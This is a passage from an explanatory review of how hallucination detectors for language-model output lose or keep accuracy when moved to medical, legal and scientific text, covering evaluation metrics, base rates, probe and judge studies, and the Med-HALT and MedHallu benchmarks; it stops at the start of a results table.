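# Domain shift in hallucination detection for medical, legal and scientific text

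## What hallucination detection is and what changes between fields

Hallucination detection is the task of finding false or unsupported statements in text written by a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a passage will continue. The model's output is usually fluent whether or not it is true, so style gives little warning of an error. Researchers have built many automatic detectors, most of them on general text such as news articles and encyclopedia questions. Medicine, law and science use different language and have their own rules about what counts as a mistake, so experiments are needed to determine how much of a detector's accuracy carries over to these fields.

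### Hallucinations and two ways of checking for them

In all three fields, a hallucination can be defined as a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source the model relies on. This definition covers failures of both faithfulness and factuality, which researchers often separate. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source. Factuality means agreement with the real world. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the original is therefore factual but unfaithful, while one that accurately repeats an article's mistakes is faithful but false.

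Definitions of hallucination differ in whether they include every factual error. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test items), limits hallucination to text that conflicts with the model's input or its training data, and exempts an answer that is wrong only because the world has changed since the model was trained. That definition suits research on how models use what they have learned, but it does not help a lawyer, who cannot rely on a precedent that a court overruled last month. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, therefore counts an answer as hallucinated if it is either incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that does not support it or does not apply. For example, an answer is misgrounded if it correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda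 v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The study classes the same statement with no citation as incomplete, since it makes no false claim about a source.

A detector takes in a text and returns a verdict, or a score for how suspicious the text is. Some detectors are small classifiers trained on labelled examples. Others measure how uncertain the model was when it wrote the text. A judge is a language model prompted to decide whether a text is correct or supported. Judges standardize evaluation and reduce human labour, but *LAMUS* (2026), a paper on finding arguments in US court decisions, lists bias, inconsistency and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt among their known weaknesses. A general-purpose judge has had no extra training for the field it is judging, while a specialized judge has been trained further on the field's texts, such as medical papers, or on the checking task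 within that field.

A detector's inputs matter as much as its type. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, define the task as using a knowledge source K, a prompt Q and a response R to estimate the probability that R is a hallucination. This is grounded detection, which judges whether a supplied source supports a statement. Without K, the task becomes closed-book detection, in which the judge has only its own knowledge. A grounded judge can pass a false statement because the source contains the same mistake, and a closed-book judge can pass the *Miranda* answer because the statement about marriage is true. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), checking factuality requires an external oracle, meaning some authority outside the model, while checking support requires only the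 evidence that the model was meant to use.

### Three errors that a lay reader would miss

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) observes that medical hallucinations tend to use clinical terms and apparently coherent logic, which makes them hard for readers without training to spot. In one of its examples, a model recommends tetracycline for a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has suspected Lyme disease. Tetracycline can treat Lyme disease, so the answer sounds plausible, but doctors avoid it in pregnancy because it can damage the child's developing teeth and bones, and amoxicillin is the safe choice.

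The legal example comes from Lexis+ AI, one of the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested. Its answer relied on the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes *Casey* and that no court has overturned. But the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, and courts now apply rational basis review, which is much easier for a state to pass.

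Kim and colleagues give a hypothetical example from science. Someone asks a model about recent trials of a new cancer drug, and it replies that a Phase III trial (the large, late-stage kind) confirmed 90% efficacy, but no such trial exists. Nothing in the wording of the reply shows that the trial is made up.

A closed-book judge with sound medical knowledge could catch the tetracycline error. A grounded judge given only the *Reynolds* opinion could easily pass the legal answer, because the opinion contains the passage the answer relies on, while the fact that undermines the answer is in a later decision by another court. For the cancer trial, there is no document to supply, so someone has to search for the trial and fail to find it.

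### How to score a detector

Errors are the positive class. TP is the number of errors the detector flags, FN the number it misses, FP the number of correct items it flags, and TN the number of correct items it passes.

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged items that are real errors |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of real errors that the detector flags |
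| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall; low if either is low |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of correct items that the detector wrongly flags |
| AUROC | P(score of a random error > score of a random correct item), ties counting half | How well the scores rank errors above correct items |

The first four measures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold, because the curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to vary, so it gives only one point on the curve.

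F1 has no fixed chance level, so it can be misleading. A detector that flags every item does not distinguish errors from correct items, but it has recall 1 and precision equal to the share of errors in the test. If half the items are wrong, its F1 is 0.67.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters who label the same items, such as a physician and a judge, agree beyond chance. It is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains that a kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance and a negative value is worse than chance. If two raters agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.6.

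### Four things that change between fields

Domain shift is a difference between the text on which developers built or tested a detector and the text on which people use it. Let x be the text, with its source if there is one, and y its label, error or correct. A collection of labelled texts has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of text and label. Domain shift is present when P_test(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives the same definition under the name dataset shift, comparing training data with data from the working environment. For a judge that nobody has trained for the field, the benchmark on which it was shown to perform well takes the place of the training data.

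*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) factors the joint distribution in two equivalent ways: P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) and P(x, y) = P(x | y) P(y). One factor can change while the other stays the same, and the remedy depends on which factor changes.

The most visible change is in the wording and length of the text. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations ("BP" can mean blood pressure or biopsy), and judges write legal opinions for lawyers who already know the background. Scientific claims, such as those in the biomedical test set SciFact, use technical vocabulary and hedged phrasing. If only this changes, P(x) differs but P(y | x), the probability that a given text is wrong, stays the same. This is usually called covariate shift. In principle, training on more text from the new field can correct it. So can retraining on the old examples with more weight on those that resemble the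 new field, which *Shift Happens* (2021) describes as a common remedy.

The base rate can change too. This is the share of items that contain an error before anyone applies a detector, P(y = error). Suppose a detector has recall 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and that it meets 1,000 statements of which 500 are wrong. It flags 450 of the errors and 50 of the correct statements, so its precision is 450/500, or 0.90. Now let only 5% of the statements be wrong. Of the 50 errors it flags 45, and of the 950 correct statements it flags 95. Precision is 45/140, about 0.32. Two flags in three are now false alarms, though the detector is exactly as good at telling the two kinds of statement apart. For any base rate π,

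precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)).

F1 falls with precision, here from 0.90 to 0.47, while recall, the false positive rate and AUROC stay the same. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) defend this property in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, against a widespread belief that AUROC overstates detectors' performance when errors are rare. A lower F1 in a new field may therefore reflect only a different base rate, whereas a clearly lower AUROC points to some other change.

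If a detector gives probabilities, Bayes' theorem can correct them for a changed base rate by multiplying the odds of an error by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. Extra training text is the wrong remedy for this change. In the example, a flagged item has odds of 9 to 1 when half the items are wrong. At a 5% base rate the prior odds drop from 1 to 1/19, so the corrected odds are 9/19 and the probability is again 0.32. With the correction, users know how far to trust a flag, but the detector is no better at separating errors from correct items. To get precision back to 0.90 at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.10 to about 0.005. The correction also requires the new base rate, which has to be estimated from a sample of checked items.

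Domain shift is harder to handle when the new field defines errors differently. In medicine, the difficulty is often partial support. If a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in adults with diabetes, and a model writes that the drug lowers blood pressure in adults, an annotator of general text might well accept the paper as support. A clinician with a non-diabetic patient may not. In law, the difficulty is authority, since the cited case has to come from the right jurisdiction and still be in force. Magesh and colleagues note that their use of "grounded" differs from the computer scientist's because an answer can follow its document faithfully and still fail if the document comes from the wrong jurisdiction. In these cases P(y | x) itself changes, so the same text gets a different label. This is concept shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call the hardest of the standard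 kinds of shift. A detector cannot learn the field's definition of an error from more medical or legal text alone. An expert has to state the rule or label examples under it, and in law the detector also needs a source that records which decisions still stand.

The last difference is the knowledge needed to recognize the error, which the standard classification does not list separately. More training text can help when that knowledge is stable and widely documented, as with tetracycline in pregnancy. It cannot supply a ruling issued after the training ended or the contents of one patient's record. If the same sentence could describe a real trial or an invented one, a closed-book detector that has never encountered the real trial can only guess. It needs a source, and also an expert if interpreting that source takes specialist training.

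Moving from general text to a specialist field usually involves several of these changes at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues described shifts in which both factors change as impossible to solve at the time. Labelled examples from the new field are the obvious solution, but they are scarce.

### Why labels are costly and most tests plant their errors

A lawyer checking one legal answer must read each cited case, assess its authority and compare it with the statement it is supposed to support. Medicine has few qualified annotators, and privacy rules limit what they may see. Kim and colleagues add that doctors who label model output usually work under time pressure, although a patient may have several conditions at once and an unusual diagnosis is not necessarily wrong. Clinicians also disagree, and a single label can hide that. Adding more LLM judges does not solve the problem. *Screening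 LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which compares candidate judges for a dental hygiene coach, acknowledges that such a comparison cannot show whether any of them is correct, and that grading many examples would be a heavy burden for an expert.

Most tests therefore use error injection. The experimenter takes a text that is presumably correct and adds a known error, leaving the rest unchanged. Since the experimenter knows where the error is, no expert has to find it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) adds that models' own errors are hard to control, whereas an experimenter can plant a single error that is easy to locate. In scientific papers, the planted error may be a reversed sign in an equation or an altered number, as in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026). *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) also keeps the correct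 version as a control. If a judge gives the two versions different verdicts, the planted error is the likely reason.

The method still needs some human checking, because a language model often writes the planted errors and some of its changes are harmless or debatable. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of rubrics (lists of criteria for marking an answer) in medicine, a second model checks that each planted error is of the intended type, could plausibly alter the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fits the surrounding text grammatically. Clinicians then review the results. Checking a proposed error is quicker than searching a whole answer for unknown ones, and this accounts for most of the time the method saves.

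Injecting errors introduces its own domain shift. Planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than those a model makes unprompted. If so, P(x | y) differs between test and use, and even recall will not carry over. The experimenter also chooses the base rate. Pairing each correct original with one faulty copy produces a test that is half errors, and HaluEval, a general benchmark for which ChatGPT was instructed to write false answers, has the same even split. Chundru and Biswas point out that real collections are skewed. If errors are rare where people use the detector, its precision on such a test will be too high, even if the planted errors perfectly imitate natural ones.

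## Trained detectors moved from general text to specialist text

The most direct way to measure how domain shift affects a detector is to train it in one field and test it in another. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with small classifiers rather than judges. Most of the detectors lost much of their accuracy, though a few kept nearly all of it. The losses are harder to explain, because the test sets usually differ in more than their subject.

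### From HaluEval to biomedical claims

Chundru and Biswas trained a grounded detector on HaluEval and tested it on SciFact. HaluEval has 10,000 items each for question answering, dialogue and summarization. They used 21,000 of the 30,000 items for training and kept 4,500 for testing. The detector is a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a fairly small language model that classifies text rather than generating it. It takes the question, the source and the response as one string. On the HaluEval test items it reached an F1 of 0.915 and an AUROC of 0.977. Averaging 20 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, raised accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2% but left AUROC almost unchanged.

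When Chundru and Biswas removed the source from the test items, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering. They take the overall fall, from 0.91 to 0.82, as evidence that the detector compares the response with the source, but this is hard to accept for question answering, where it picked out ChatGPT's false answers almost as well without the source. The detector may have learned what ChatGPT's planted errors look like, which would be of little use on text that ChatGPT did not write.

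The claims in SciFact are short sentences that people, not models, wrote from citations in scientific papers, and the evidence comes from 5,183 abstracts. Chundru and Biswas extracted 693 claim-evidence pairs. They counted a claim as faithful if the evidence supports it and as a hallucination if the evidence contradicts it. They used 484 pairs for training and 106 for testing. They compared the HaluEval detector with three others that had some training on SciFact. One started from PubMedBERT, a model pre-trained on biomedical abstracts and papers. The table's first two rows, added here for comparison, assume that 37 of the 106 test claims are hallucinations, which fits the reported scores.

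| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0.651 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flag everything | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval only | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa trained on SciFact only | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.472 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT trained on SciFact | 0.764 | 0.627 | 0.808 |

On SciFact, the HaluEval detector's accuracy and its F1 of 0.517 are exactly those of a detector that flags every claim, so the F1 doesn't show that it partly works. Of the four detectors, only PubMedBERT is more accurate than one that flags nothing, and its advantage is much clearer in AUROC than in F1.

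Chundru and Biswas conclude that the text a model is pre-trained on matters more than the examples used for fine-tuning, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. With so few test claims, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05 or 0.06, so PubMedBERT is clearly ahead but the order of the other three could be due to chance. DeBERTa also seems to need more training examples than SciFact has. On HaluEval, its F1 was only 0.01 with 2,100 training examples and 0.70 with about 5,300. PubMedBERT's pre-training data may also have included some of SciFact's abstracts. The experiment does show a general detector failing completely and a specialized one doing fairly well after a few hundred labelled examples, but it cannot show whether the general detector failed because of the biomedical language, the form of the claims or the switch from ChatGPT's errors to human-written ones.

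### Hallucination neurons

Other detectors use the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer. Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict whether its answer will be wrong. They found these "hallucination neurons" using general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether the same neurons predict errors in other fields.

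Their method gives each neuron j a score for each question,

cⱼ = aⱼ × ‖wⱼ‖,

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation and ‖wⱼ‖ is the size of the weights that carry its output to the rest of the model. A neuron therefore scores highly if it is active and has a strong influence downstream. Vaddi and Vaddi put 1,000 questions per field to each model, marked the answers right or wrong, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the mark from the scores. The regression has an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the weights to zero. The few neurons that keep a weight are the hallucination neurons for that field.

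They did this for six fields, not including medicine, and for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Nemotron, Phi, Mistral and Llama families. They then applied every classifier to every field. The AUROCs in the table are averages over the five models.

| Field | Test set | Answer format | Trained in the same field | Trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | TriviaQA | Free text | 0.861 | 0.861 |
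| Law | CaseHOLD | Five options | 0.796 | 0.582 |
| Finance | FinancialPhraseBank | Three classes | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Science | ARC-Challenge | Four options | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Moral judgment | ETHICS | Two classes | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Code security | Devign | Two classes | 0.585 | 0.510 |

Mean AUROC over all pairs of fields was 0.783 within a field and 0.563 across fields. The gap appeared in every model, ranging from 0.16 to 0.29. Individual results are less reliable than these averages because some are based on as few as 26 test answers.

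Some transferred classifiers scored well below chance. With Phi-3.5, the classifier trained on law had an AUROC of 0.256 on moral judgment, so it tended to rank correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that different fields involve different hallucination neurons, but two of their results make this less certain. When they retrained a classifier on the same field with a new random seed, the old and new sets of neurons had an average overlap of only 0.467 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant.

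The neurons thus seem to mark errors without causing them, and they may mark something that merely accompanies errors in a particular test. For example, if a model calls too many actions immoral, neurons that respond to the answer "immoral" will predict its mistakes on the moral questions, but there is no reason to expect them to predict mistakes about case law.

Detectors transferred best between law and science, scoring 0.698 from law to science and 0.722 from science to law. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both fields rely on structured reasoning. But these are also the only two test sets in which the model chooses among several written answers, so the shared format could explain the result equally well. Moral judgment and code also share a format, with two classes each, but detectors hardly transfer between them. This is only weak evidence against the format explanation, because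 the code detector barely works even on code.

### Geometric measures and shifted scores

Vaddi and Vaddi computed each AUROC within a single target field. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the items, so it would not have changed if all scores in that field had been higher or lower by the same amount than in the training field. Such a shift does cause trouble when one detector has to cover several fields at once. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) give an example in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, using measures that need no training.

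Their measures describe the hidden states of a model, the lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. The hidden score is the logarithm of the volume that these lists span, divided by the number of tokens. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the lists spread over directions, and the attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word occurs in a list, each with a ready-made numerical answer. They made wrong answers by adding a number to the correct answer.

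On the largest errors, the best measure reached an AUROC of 0.92 for multiplication, 0.75 for history and 0.65 for counting. When the three kinds of question were mixed, the hidden score fell to 0.57, matrix entropy to 0.56 and the attention score to 0.60. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the best-performing layer. The measures do poorly on the mixture because typical scores differ more between kinds of question than between right and wrong answers. If nearly all history answers score higher than nearly all multiplication answers, a correct date will usually be ranked as more likely to be wrong than a multiplication answer that is far off.

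Yeats and colleagues correct for this by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer and compute the measure f for all six copies. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation over the copies, the normalized score is

f* = (f − μ) / σ.

A correct answer should score lower than altered versions of itself, whatever scores are typical for the field. On the mixed questions, and on the smallest errors, normalization raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score, from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

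This is a large gain without any labels from the new field, but it depends on conditions that specialist text rarely meets. The method needs the exact position of the answer, and a sentence in a clinical summary may contain several facts that could each be wrong. It also needs a set of plausible near misses, which are obvious for a number but not for a drug or a legal precedent. The model must represent the right answer differently from these near misses, which is unlikely if it never learned the fact. Yeats and colleagues tested only one model, on answers built from a template.

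### Other things that change with the field

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that a detector of their kind needs separate calibration, with new labels, for each field. These experiments don't establish that this is true of all detectors, because in most of them the error rate and the format change along with the field, so the loss of accuracy may not come from the field itself.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) clearly illustrates the problem with error rates. Cherif applied six detection methods to 600 answers from four small models, 200 in each of three fields. The models were wrong on 2.5% of the commonsense questions, 74% of the open-domain questions and 93% of the science questions. Cherif then chose the threshold that gave the best F1 in one field and applied it in the others. The thresholds from science had an average F1 over the six methods of 0.85 on science and 0.06 on commonsense.

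Cherif attributes this apparent total failure to transfer mainly to class frequencies. At these error rates, a detector that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.96 on science and 0.05 on commonsense. AUROC avoids this problem within one field, but the commonsense set contains only five errors, so even the best AUROC on it, 0.932, is weak evidence.

The field names are also imprecise. The "science" questions come from TruthfulQA, a general benchmark built around common misconceptions. The "commonsense" questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that Vaddi and Vaddi use as their science field. A field's error rate also depends on the model. Cherif's small models were wrong 93% of the time on TruthfulQA. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports 370 wrong answers out of 817, or 45%, from a 7-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark.

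When a test pools several sets of items with different error rates, a detector can also look better than it is, even by AUROC. In Cherif's data, a detector that only recognized which of the three sets a question came from would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.91, even though it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones within any set. The best real method reached 0.688. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a smaller effect on a benchmark of grounded answers, where one detector's AUROC was 0.924 on the pooled items and 0.901 averaged over tasks.

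A detector can fail to transfer when the answer format changes, even if the questions stay the same. Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, on a model's hidden states. On TruthfulQA, it distinguished ready-made true answers from ready-made false ones with an AUROC of 0.943. They then scored answers the model had written itself, using a single direction: the average difference between the hidden states of the true and false ready-made answers. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first comes from a full probe and the second from a single direction. However, a single direction reached 0.815 on ready-made answers with a closely related model. The result is relevant to every detector trained on planted errors.

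A small change of wording can reverse a detector's labels. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes that separate true from false statements almost perfectly get them backwards when the same facts are stated with "not". This happens in early layers and disappears in the middle ones. A below-chance AUROC, like those Vaddi and Vaddi report, therefore doesn't prove that two fields involve different mechanisms.

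Tests can also overstate how well a detector transfers. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lies transferred between three subject areas with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six directions. But all the lies followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

### Detectors that kept most of their accuracy

The best evidence against one detector per field comes from *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026), which trained probes on three sets of general questions and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. All four sets contain factual questions, so the format changes less than between HaluEval and SciFact. Across four models, a standard probe called SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 on BioASQ when trained on BioASQ itself, but only 0.55 to 0.64 when trained on the general questions.

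Yao and colleagues suspected that much of the difference between fields comes from the question. They therefore subtract from the answer's hidden state h_A the part that points in the same direction as the question's hidden state h_Q:

v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q.

A probe trained on v, using only general questions, reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.78 on BioASQ. The same kind of probe trained on BioASQ reached 0.75 to 0.80, so the change of field lowered AUROC by less than 0.03. The subtraction explains only part of this performance, because Yao and colleagues also select the most informative layers and neurons. With that selection alone, AUROC on two of the models was 0.66 and 0.72, compared with 0.77 and 0.78 for the full method. Training in the field still has an advantage. Their best BioASQ-trained detector, which also uses the question's hidden state, reached 0.81 to 0.86.

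Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, look for a sign of error that is the same across domains. They ask the model a series of follow-up questions, score each of up to 20 replies with SAPLMA, and measure the sharpest spike in the scores, max |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|, where Sₖ is the score of reply k. They reason that a model that starts from a false answer should be more likely to contradict itself later. When they trained on one dataset and tested on a mixture of five others, the average spike was more than twice as large after false answers as after true ones, and the method transferred better than the detectors they compared it with. The six datasets cover general knowledge, commonsense, reading and mathematics, but not medicine or law, and the follow-up questions add a lot of computation.

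A simpler remedy is to train on more varied text. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly. For three instruction-tuned models, training on three datasets together raised AUROC by 23 to 42 points on a dataset left out of training, but the gain was very small for the much older GPT-2. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) reports that signals from hidden states carry over between domains for most of six models, but both domains are sets of general questions in Arabic, so the result is weak evidence about specialist fields.

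### What a clean test would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the field, an experimenter would have one model answer all the questions in the same format, either always with a source or always without one. The errors would be all natural or all planted, and the same rule would define an error in every field. The training sets would be the same size, and the experimenter would drop items at random until the error rates matched. Estimating an AUROC of about 0.8 to within 0.05 would also take roughly 150 errors and 150 correct items, several times what SciFact provided for testing.

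A study of this shift would also need a second general dataset as a control. If a detector trained on one set of general questions loses as much accuracy on another general set as it does on medical questions, medicine is not the cause. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a useful baseline, a classifier that uses only the wording of the text and is trained and transferred in the same way as the detector. One of its examples moves from statements that one number is larger than another to statements that it is smaller. The wording classifier had an accuracy of 0.00 and a published probe of Llama 2 13B had 0.07, so the probe's failure may be mostly due to wording. The probe of the 70B version had 0.55.

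Yao and colleagues come closest to this design, and their results suggest that much of the loss in ordinary probes is avoidable. These experiments include no comparable test for law, and their only legal material is a multiple-choice set. A clean test uses a single labelling rule, so it would also leave out concept shift, the part of the difficulty that arises when a field has its own definition of an error. For someone choosing a detector for a hospital or a law firm, the size of a loss matters more than its cause, and measuring it takes a labelled sample of the text the detector will check. A detector trained on medical exam questions, for example, would need to be tested on labelled clinical notes before anyone used it on them.

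## Medical test questions: Med-HALT and MedHallu

The detectors in the previous section were mostly small classifiers trained in one field and tested in another. A language model used as a judge needs no such training, since anyone can give it a medical answer and ask whether it is right. People often cite two benchmarks made from medical questions, Med-HALT and MedHallu, as evidence of how well this works, but Med-HALT, the older one, does not measure this.

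### Med-HALT tests whether a model invents things

*Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) builds two reasoning tests from 18,866 multiple-choice questions from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. In the false confidence test, the model receives a question and a randomly chosen option presented as the correct answer, and has to evaluate that suggestion. In the none-of-the-above test, "None of the above" replaces the correct option, so the model has to reject all the others. A third reasoning test has 1,858 nonsensical questions, some written by experts and the rest by GPT-3.5, which the model should recognize as fake.

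Four memory tests use 4,916 articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The model has to produce an article's link from its title or abstract, or its title from its link or identifier.

As in many medical exams, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.25. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right scores (60 − 0.25 × 40) / 100 = 0.5. The formula has no separate outcome for a model that declines to answer. If a blank answer earned 0, guessing would raise the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeded 20%. The published scores are total points divided by 100, not averages, so they grow with the number of questions, which makes accuracy easier to compare.

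| Model | False confidence | None of the above | Fake questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 27.6% | 71.6% |
| Text-Davinci | 16.8% | 63.9% | 82.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 18.7% | 58.7% | 99.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 42.2% | 77.5% | 97.3% |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 13.3% | 15.0% | 5.5% |

Pal and colleagues credit Falcon 40B with telling real questions from fake ones, but they don't describe any real questions in that test. A model that called every question fake would score 100%, as would one that always chose "None of the above" in the other test. The same problem affects their conclusion that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, makes hallucination worse, because the untuned Llama-2 may have rejected nearly everything. In the memory tests, GPT-3.5 recovered 0.3% of titles from identifiers. Falcon 40B scored 40.46% on three of the four tests, and MPT 7B,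 an unrelated model, got the same score on one of them. These matching scores look more like the result of a constant answer that happened to be marked correct than of memory.

Med-HALT measures how a model responds to questions that are likely to make it hallucinate. A detection test would present finished answers, some right and some wrong, and count the errors caught and the false alarms. Med-HALT's false confidence test is the closest to this, but its single accuracy figure does not separate wrong suggestions the model accepted from right ones it rejected.

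Researchers have kept using the tests. Kim and colleagues ran them on newer models. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, instructs its judge to award a point whenever a response amounts to "None of the above" or calls the question wrong, which again rewards a model for always giving the same answer. In *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that isolated exam questions leave out the changing context of a real consultation. Some of the questions are also poor. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) had a physician review samples from two of the exam collections behind Med-HALT. One question asks for the concentration of tropicamide, an eye drop, and offers 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 with no units.

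### How Pandit and colleagues built MedHallu

Two years later, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a true detection test, *MedHallu*, from PubMedQA, a dataset of questions drawn from biomedical papers. Each question comes with source text from the paper's abstract and an answer, usually the paper's own conclusion. The team took all 1,000 expert-labelled questions and 9,000 of the 211,000 machine-labelled ones. They then used a five-step pipeline to produce a hard-to-spot wrong answer for each question.

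1. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, reads the question, the source and the correct answer, and writes an answer that sounds similar but is wrong. It chooses among four kinds of error: misreading the question, leaving out essential information, naming the wrong biological mechanism, and inventing methods or data. In the prompt's example, the question asks for the primary cause of type 1 diabetes. The correct answer is that the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, and the wrong answer blames a virus that attacks the pancreas.
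2. Three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, see the two answers side by side without the source, and each picks the one that seems more accurate. If the wrong answer fools all three, the item is "hard". If it fools two it is "medium", and if it fools one it is "easy". A wrong answer that fools none of them fails.
3. A small classifier checks that the two answers differ in meaning. It estimates how strongly the wrong answer H implies the correct answer G, and how strongly G implies H. The wrong answer passes if min(NLI(H → G), NLI(G → H)) < 0.75, where NLI is the classifier's score for "the first text implies the second". Two paraphrases would imply each other, so both scores would be high and H would fail.
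4. For answers that fail either check, GPT-4o mini writes feedback on what gives the answer away, and the generator tries again, up to five times in all.
5. If every attempt fails, the pipeline keeps the attempt most similar to the correct answer and labels it easy.

The difficulty levels therefore describe what fooled three fairly small models, and an "easy" item may have fooled none of them. They are weak evidence of what would fool a physician. Among the 1,000 expert-labelled questions, *When Rubrics Fail* counts 408 hard items, 318 medium and 274 easy.

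Pandit and colleagues also examined what makes a wrong answer convincing. They generated 50 wrong answers per question and grouped those that meant the same thing. Within a group, either all the answers tended to fool the models or none did, so meaning seems to matter more than phrasing. The groups that fooled the models were closer to the correct answer, but the difference in average cosine similarity (0.715 versus 0.696) was very small, though statistically significant.

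### Why a constant answer beats most of the judges

To test detection, Pandit and colleagues gave each judge a question and one answer, and asked it to return 1 if the answer was hallucinated and 0 if it was factual. They ran every judge twice, once without the source and once with it. GPT-4o did best. Without the source, its F1 was 0.737 overall and 0.625 on hard items. With the source, these scores rose to 0.877 and 0.811.

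These figures mean little without the base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated, which Pandit and colleagues do not state. It is almost certainly close to half. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a paper on a safety system for medical chatbots, says that each MedHallu sample pairs a question with one true and one hallucinated answer. AIMS's *MedHELM MedHallu*, a page on a later run of the test, lists 2,000 items for 1,000 cases, which also fits one answer of each kind per case. The published results also put an upper limit on the base rate. When given the source, Qwen2.5-3B had an F1 of 0.676 and a precision of 0.514, which implies that it flagged nearly 99% of the hallucinated answers. Even if it flagged every correct answer too, its precision could be that low only if hallucinated answers made up no more than about 52% of the items.

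Because half the answers are hallucinated, a judge that always answers "hallucinated" has an F1 of 0.667. Without the source, only GPT-4o among the 14 judges scored higher, and on hard items even GPT-4o scored lower, at 0.625.

The other 13 judges may still be useful, because a judge that flags few answers can have a low F1 and still distinguish errors from correct answers. Recall can be calculated from precision P and F1 as F1 × P / (2P − F1). When half the answers contain errors, the false positive rate is recall × (1 − P) / P, and accuracy is (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2. The accuracy columns below use these formulas. The first two rows are baselines.

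| Judge | F1, no source | F1 on hard items, no source | Accuracy, no source | F1, with source | Accuracy, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
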